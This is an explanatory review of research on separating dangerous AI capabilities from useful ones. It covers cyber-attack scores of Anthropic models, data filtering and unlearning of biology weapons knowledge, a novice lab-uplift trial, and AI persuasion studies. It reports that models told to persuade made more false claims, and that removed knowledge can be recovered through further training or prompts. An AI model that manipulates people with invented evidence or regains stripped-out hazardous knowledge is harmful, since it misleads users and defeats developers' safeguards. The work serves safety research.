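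Anthropic may instead have trained the model directly on attacks, through reinforcement learning. Attacks suit this kind of training because a program can check whether an attack worked far more easily than it can produce one, free software offers almost endless practice targets, and AI companies had already built the equipment to train models on coding. The model's security scores also rose much more than most of its other scores, and a jump in one field often follows training aimed at that field. If so, the skill is easier to separate from useful ones than Anthropic's account implies, since a developer could leave the training out. Other developers could also copy the skill more easily, because they could train a less capable model in the same way.

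This hypothesis is an outsider's inference and conflicts with what Anthropic says. Anthropic's wording may not rule it out entirely, since a company could include some security exercises in a broad mix of coding tasks without explicitly aiming to make a model better at attacks.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, was two or three months ahead.

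It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding security holes. Serious holes recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software, so people may simply have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor hole and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already scanned curl with other AI tools, and their leader saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did notably better than those tools.

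A jump concentrated in exploits would be expected from direct training on attacks, because a working exploit is the natural thing to reward, but general improvement could also produce it. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new skill, so we can't tell from the size of the jump whether it came from direct training or general improvement.

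### Two models with no deliberate cyber training

Later models from Anthropic come closer to testing the two explanations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, says that the company chose not to train either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on computer security tasks. Opus 5 was much better in general, and its score on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software engineering, was more than double that of Opus 4.8. If security skill came mainly from direct training, the two models should have had similar security scores.

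Anthropic compared them on several tests, with Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, as a third model:

- OSS-Fuzz uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no clue about what is wrong, and its score rises from a simple crash to full control of the program.
- In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the browser's engine and has to produce a working exploit. It gets five attempts at each.
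- ExploitBench covers 41 known holes in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks that take many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these runs, so the scores mostly reflect what the models could do.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
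| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

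Opus 5 found something on twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8, and on almost as many as Mythos 5. It also did slightly better than Mythos Preview, which found something on 76.7% of targets in Anthropic's earlier testing. Opus 5 evidently became good at finding vulnerabilities even though Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks. This is the best evidence that the skill comes with general ability.

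Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits but stayed well behind Mythos 5, even though it equalled or beat the Mythos family on many tests of coding and office work. So something more specific than general ability seems to contribute too. It could be direct training, the size of the model, or its ability to keep making progress over a long task. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, another test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. This suggests that part of the gap comes from Mythos 5 being better at making progress over long tasks.

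Leaving cyber tasks out of training seems to sacrifice little usefulness, since Opus 5 led several coding tests without them. It reduces the harm from finding vulnerabilities only slightly, but may substantially reduce the harm from exploiting them. Much of the danger would therefore remain after this first step.

Models with similar general scores can differ widely in at least some security skills, even when neither was deliberately trained on cyber tasks. Anthropic gave no such training to Claude Sonnet 5 or the more expensive Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026), Sonnet 5's overall performance approached that of Opus 4.8. But it solved only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8, perhaps because small weaknesses matter more in long attacks.

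A few easily exploited security holes can also dominate the Firefox scores. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed an exploit in more than 70% of attempts in the full test, but in only 4.4% when the two easiest holes were removed. It still made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts without them. A model that learns to exploit one or two holes reliably can thus gain tens of percentage points, so the rise from 8.8% to 52.4% may overstate how much more skilled Opus 5 was in general.

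### Tests by the British government

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The main range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* simulates a company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

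AISI later tested an early version of Opus 5, which finished the same range in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with some basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not finish a third range, a simulated industrial control system that only Mythos Preview has completed. AISI concluded that all three models were about equally capable of attacking small company networks with weak security.

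That seems to contradict Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 remained substantially behind, probably because the tests require different skills. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to find these weaknesses and combine them in the right order, but may never need to write a difficult new exploit, so Opus 5's disadvantage would matter less. Many real networks have the same weaknesses, so a model with no deliberate cyber training may be nearly as dangerous to a poorly defended company as one that is much better at exploits.

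The ranges are still easier than many real targets because the model starts with access to the network, no human defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

AISI also has a separate set of expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview 68.6% (AISI had earlier reported 73%). GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the 32-step attack. Two companies therefore reached about the same level at about the same time. That fits the view that the skill comes with general progress, although both companies could have trained their models for it.

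### Other explanations for the scores

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ in more than general ability, and outsiders don't know how. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, design, training data or methods, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the same gaps for Mythos 5. The comparison with Mythos 5 is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, as for Opus 5, which would fit a larger model but is weak evidence of size. If Mythos 5 is larger and also had cyber training, outsiders can't tell whether size or training explains its lead in exploits.

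The phrase "cyber tasks" is also vague. A model trained without security exercises can still learn a lot about security from pretraining text. Ordinary coding exercises include fixing bugs, some of which are security holes. So Opus 5 probably had some relevant practice even if Anthropic fully kept its word.

Some of the gain may come from knowledge rather than skill. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026. By then the Firefox holes were public and a patched version existed, so Opus 5's training text could include descriptions of them. It also learned partly from text that other models generated. CyScenarioBench should be less vulnerable to this, because Irregular wrote its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was smaller there, at 33.7% to 24.4%. But that test also measures a different ability, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the larger gains on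 other tests came from memory.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and designed both OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. On ExploitGym, the model under test judged whether its own exploits used the intended vulnerability. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting Opus 5 as weak enough at attacks to be sold widely. AISI's results are a useful check on the scores, but AISI cannot confirm what Anthropic did in training.

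A clean experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with cyber tasks and once without, and compare the two versions on coding and attacks. This would show how much the tasks improve the model's attack skills and whether leaving them out makes the model worse at anything else.

### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a little over a week after announcing Mythos Preview. With this model, it went further than avoiding cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that the company experimented with reducing certain cyber capabilities during training while leaving others alone. Little is public about the method.

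The scores are roughly what one would expect if it had worked, since general ability rose while a measure of security skill barely changed. Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at coding, and it scored 80.6% on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz describes the two models' security skills as similar. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security holes from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 74% according to Epoch AI, and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% according to Anthropic.

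However, neither of the tests that allow a comparison of the two models is very sensitive. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. On the Firefox test, both models scored near the bottom. Opus 4.6 produced two complete exploits in several hundred attempts, and Opus 4.7 produced about three in 250. A real difference in skill could easily fail to show up in such scores. A flat score could also mean that the model had become less inclined to use a skill it still had.

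Opus 4.8 soon scored higher on both tests, although Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for that model. Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym and at least partly succeeded on the Firefox test 68.8% of the time, nearly double Opus 4.7's 35.2%. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal, and Opus 4.7 reached a higher severity level on three targets than Opus 4.8 did on any. If the experiment did hold back Opus 4.7, it kept the model at about the level of Opus 4.6, which general progress had surpassed on most tests by June 2026.

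## What is lost when dangerous knowledge is removed

Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7 concerned a skill. Dangerous facts about biology and chemistry should be easier to remove, and if developers can't remove those without losing much useful capability, they are unlikely to do better with skills.

### The argument that removal must fail

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons to doubt that removing dangerous knowledge can work. The same information often serves both good and bad purposes, so removing it also deprives legitimate users of it. A capable model may also rebuild what it has lost by combining harmless facts it still has.

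Suppose a developer deletes every statement that mixing bleach and ammonia makes a toxic gas from a model's training data. A model that knows what bleach contains and how that substance reacts with ammonia can still work out the danger. To prevent this, the developer has to either remove one of those two facts as well, although ordinary chemistry depends on them, or make the model worse at reasoning in general. The developer could also try to train the model to reason normally about everything except this pair of facts, but networks tend to learn simple rules, so such a narrow exception would probably be easy to get around. Most of the deleted statements were also safety warnings, so the model is now worse at helping people avoid accidental poisoning.

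Barez and colleagues add that the side effects of removing knowledge are hard to predict. A model that has lost one method for making a harmful substance might suggest another method. They think removal is much more promising for privacy, where the target is a specific record such as somebody's address.

That comparison also suggests a weakness in the argument. A model can derive the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia from textbook chemistry, but it may not be able to derive the result of a particular laboratory experiment from anything else it has learned, just as it can't derive an address. So the argument implies that removal will fail for knowledge a model can derive, and will do damage wherever harmful and useful facts overlap.

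### Leaving the text out of training

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. Typically, a program scores each document for how likely it is to be dangerous, and the developer drops every document above some threshold. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. Testing a filter is expensive because a fair comparison requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without.

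*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). It measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover biological processes and laboratory techniques that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They are a proxy for the truly dangerous knowledge, which researchers could not safely publish.

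The filter starts with a list of terms that are common in documents about these topics and rare elsewhere. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the research group's own summary of the work, the list has about 6,000 terms and the filter checked more than 400 million documents. Any document with at least two of the terms is suspect. O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions:

- The strong filter drops every suspect document. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main body of training text and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality batch that the models saw last.
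- The weak filter treats the main body in the same way. In the last batch, it passes the suspect documents to a small language model, which had learned from examples labelled by experts, and drops only those that this model also considers dangerous. This removed 4.96% of the batch.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model, so any difference in results should come from the content of their training data rather than the amount.

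The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that requires the model to complete a statement instead of choosing from a list. Filtering also lowered the score on the multiple-choice version, though by less than the best methods that developers apply after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on three tests of common sense and text completion, or on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, without its biology sections. By these measures, the dangerous knowledge can be removed with little or no loss of other abilities.

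Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to teach the missing material back to their filtered models. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times more than models with earlier safeguards added after training. They acknowledge that this is not a lot of text in absolute terms, and it is only about 0.05% of what the models originally learned from. They expect attackers to find collecting good text harder than training on it, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

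Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Many assistants can now search the web, so a filtered assistant may find the information that was removed from its training data. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a chosen topic, prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and relevant text in the prompt.

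Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavioural tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas toxic behaviour doesn't depend on particular facts.

The paper's main result is weak evidence against the claim that models rebuild what they have lost. The researchers stopped improving the unfiltered model once it could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and none of the models had been post-trained as assistants. Models this limited would struggle to combine facts they do know, so we can't infer that a leading model of 2026 would also fail to fill the gaps.

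### Which useful knowledge goes first

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly.

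This is a modest success, because there was little knowledge to remove and two-thirds of it remained. Stricter thresholds remove more, but Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly causes losses in ordinary chemistry and biology. That fits the first premise of Barez and colleagues. A developer can remove some dangerous knowledge with almost no other loss, but removing more of it starts to remove useful science too.

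Better filters would reduce the loss, but they are hard to build. Chen and colleagues added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the best of their classifiers at telling harmful documents from harmless ones in a preliminary test. The model trained with this check did slightly better on the dangerous questions than it would have with no filter. The preliminary test used documents written by language models, and real web pages may be too different for its results to carry over.

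Companies already filter dangerous knowledge from training data, but outsiders can't measure what is lost. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training text of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, told the magazine that AI companies are very secretive about pretraining.

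Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. A vaccine researcher may need these sequences. According to the paper, it is an open question whether results from language models also hold for models trained on biological sequences.

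### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents to remove dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge. An article about hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a filter that drops the article also removes everything in it about growing lettuce. If the filter keeps the article, the model still learns from that sentence, and models can learn quite a lot from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

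In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that example and propose filtering individual tokens. A classifier marks tokens about the unwanted subject, and the model either does not learn to predict them or is given a blank in their place. The classifier has to use context, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

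For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. When medical tokens were blanked out of the training data for the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data could have predicted medical text equally well with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on token-filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly lower than normal in biology, and about normal in other subjects.

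The gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data widened as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If larger models were better at making up for missing training data, we would expect the gap to narrow.

However, Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, including most of the facts from which a model might have worked out the rest. The recombination argument is about removing a few dangerous facts from a model that otherwise has broad knowledge. A developer might avoid this problem by removing the whole field, but removing dangerous virology this way would leave the model knowing hardly any virology. Rathi and Radford's largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of a field a developer would have to remove to stop a strong model from rebuilding the dangerous part.

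Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. A model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, without refusing more of the other questions. The filtered model probably only had to recognise that the words were unfamiliar. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily make one refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

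### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. An alternative is to let the model learn the dangerous material but store it in a part of the network that the developer can later remove.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of each layer for dangerous knowledge. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the developer switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Most of the text has no label and trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

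The method is more tolerant of labelling mistakes because, once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about that subject also tends to change those weights more than the others. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens.

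They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model was slightly worse at general subjects, as if it had trained with about 5% less computing power. To see what happened to neighbouring subjects, they compared it with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

Even the first filtered model got worse at those neighbouring subjects, though it was trained on every article that Wikipedia's classifier assigned to them. So useful knowledge of medicine and chemistry partly depends on biology, and the link here is by mechanism. The model with removable weights lost more knowledge of biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it did worse than the first but better than the second, which was filtered more strictly. It was therefore a better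 compromise than the stricter filter, but it still lost some useful knowledge.

These models were too small for WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues could only measure how well the models predicted text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, a more modern design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method starts from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. During further training, dangerous text changes only a few designated experts. General text passes through the other experts, which gradually lose the dangerous knowledge. The developer can then remove the designated experts.

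If a model's dangerous knowledge is confined to a removable part, the developer gets two models from one training run. Vetted biosecurity researchers could use the complete model, and everyone else would use the reduced one. Unlike filtering, this lets the developer treat a researcher and an attacker differently even when both need the same answer, as long as someone checks who is asking. The public would still lose any useful knowledge that was removed along with the dangerous knowledge.

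### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. It takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch. A well-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with the WMDP tests. RMU trains the model so that its internal activity on text about the unwanted subject moves towards a random pattern, which leaves later layers without meaningful input. It also trains the model to keep its activity on other text close to what it was before.

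RMU relies on a developer being able to sort knowledge into a set to forget and a set to keep. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the sets overlap. Suppose a developer has to make a model unlearn a banned manual on explosives, which also explains that some gases burn only when mixed with oxygen. If a school textbook contains the same fact, a model that has properly unlearned the manual should still be able to state it, because a model trained only on the textbook could.

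DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung and colleagues, tested nine recent unlearning methods on documents that contained both shared and unique facts, using seven metrics. The methods often removed the wording of the unwanted text, but they did poorly at separating shared knowledge from unique knowledge. They either erased facts that the model should have kept or failed to remove facts that it should have lost. DUSK doesn't test dangerous biology, but the same problem should occur there, since papers on dangerous viruses contain a great deal of ordinary virology.

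Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. A low score after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than the same score after filtering the training data.

### What the benchmarks miss

The experiments with filters showed little or no loss outside biology, but none of them measured how useful the filtered models were to working biologists, the people most likely to notice a loss. MMLU consists of exam questions, and a virologist who wants help with a failed experiment needs much more specialised knowledge.

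An average score can also hide a large loss to a small group. If one question in 500 concerns a virologist's speciality, a model that gets all such questions wrong loses at most 0.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points on their WMDP scores, so a 0.2-point loss on a similar test could easily go unnoticed.

A drop in a model's WMDP score measures both some of the harm removed and some of the usefulness lost. The benchmark's questions are about dual-use techniques, and O'Brien and colleagues chose it partly because the answers are harmless. A filtered model that fails these questions is counted as safer, but it also knows less about techniques that legitimate laboratories use. A researcher who counts the drop only as harm removed will underestimate how much usefulness is lost for a given reduction in harm.

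The loss may be smaller for users who can supply the missing information. A virologist can give a filtered model the relevant paper, and the model will often be able to use it. But an attacker who has the paper can do the same, so filtering also provides less protection.

### How much the knowledge helps a novice

Whether removing dangerous knowledge is worth the lost capability also depends on how much harm the knowledge does. A high score on biology questions doesn't mean that a model can help an untrained person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can provide such help. Their randomised trial included 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

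The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

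Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). In the easiest task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Combining all the results, they estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

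The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching somebody perform a technique may teach it much better than reading about it.

The trial did not compare filtered models with unfiltered ones. But a filter could hardly have hindered these novices more than taking the models away, so its benefit would probably have been modest too. Even a modest benefit could justify some loss of usefulness, because the worst outcomes are so severe.

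The trial is also limited as evidence. Far fewer people finished the core tasks than Hong and colleagues expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

They also suggest that experts may get more from a model than novices do, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If so, working biologists lose the most from a filter, and it most hinders attackers with scientific training, whom the trial did not include.

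## Why a model that explains well also persuades well

A developer can leave documents about dangerous viruses out of the training text, but there is no similar set of documents to remove for persuasion. A model can learn to persuade from textbooks, newspaper columns, court judgments and online arguments, and developers want it to learn from nearly all of these. Any reduction in persuasiveness that doesn't make the model worse at explaining would have to come from later training, instructions, or how the model handles claims it has reason to doubt.

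### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion covers any communication that changes someone's beliefs. Manipulation is narrower and usually means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for instance by lying to them, hiding facts they would want to know, or exploiting fears unrelated to the question.

Measuring how much a model changes someone's belief doesn't show whether it explained or manipulated. Suppose two chatbots each raise a parent's confidence in a vaccine from 40% to 70%. One explains how the trials worked and how rare the serious side effects were. The other invents a doctor who gave the vaccine to her own children. The shift is the same and the conclusion is true both times, but the second chatbot has manipulated the parent.

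Checking that each statement is true is also not enough. A chatbot could list every reported side effect of a vaccine and leave out how many millions of people took it. To classify a conversation, we need to know which claims the model made, whether they were true, and what it omitted. Most experiments measure the change in belief and some also check the claims, but omissions are much harder to count.

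### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

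The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

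The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of fact-checkable claims it made. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between all the conditions in the experiments. We would expect roughly this if persuading somebody mostly means explaining the case for a position in detail.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reached a similar conclusion about elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia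 (2025), evidence and arguments about policy persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

### Models against expert persuaders

If facts matter most, a model should have an advantage over people, because people can recall and type only a limited number of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants were not told whether their partner was a model or a person. The table gives effects in points on the same 0 to 100 scale, this time relative to people who chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

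| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers, the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have replied | 9.7 | 4.1 |
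| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of these people also had a chance at a £1,000 prize. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved so little on their earlier results that the difference could have been due to chance.

The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6). It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of information it can deliver, not from any special skill with people.

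Participants also rated the slower AI as a worse teacher. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. This is the most direct evidence that persuasion and explanation are inseparable because they share a mechanism, since a single restriction reduced both. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had tested what participants learned, because participants felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims just as often as from accurate ones.

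In a separate experiment, the AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6p more per person and the AI raised 21.3p more.

These effects mostly faded. When researchers resurveyed some participants 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. One conversation therefore has much less influence than the immediate results suggest. Nobody has tested whether the effects of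 repeated conversations accumulate, which matters more for a chatbot that people use every day.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Telling it to use facts led to about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

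Hackenburg and colleagues also found more persuasion and more inaccurate claims when they combined all the most persuasive options. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

False claims don't seem to explain why models persuade well, even though someone free to invent evidence can invent better evidence. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They told one large model to use fabricated information and it did not become more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

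If false claims are only as persuasive as true ones, a model with enough true claims doesn't become more persuasive by using false ones instead. Accuracy probably falls because the model runs out of true claims. A model asked for 25 facts about a narrow point of British transport policy may have learned only 15 and guess the rest, much as it guesses birthdays. The falsehoods would then be a form of hallucination, which developers can reduce by training the model to abstain, though its list of arguments would be somewhat shorter.

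Two other results suggest that inaccuracy is separable from persuasiveness. When the researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

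### How much comes with general ability

We can estimate how much of a model's persuasiveness comes with general ability by studying models that nobody trained to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same training in ordinary conversation, so that the models differed mainly in the computing power used in pretraining. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion, so the larger models, which were better at most things, were also more persuasive.

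The experiments also measured what several additions contributed. The last column of the table is a simple calculation of how much of the total was there before each addition.

| Addition | Effect without it | Gain | Share already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power than the leading models of early 2025 (a projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 87% |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | 71% |
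| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 76% |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 94% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 79% |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 | 95% |

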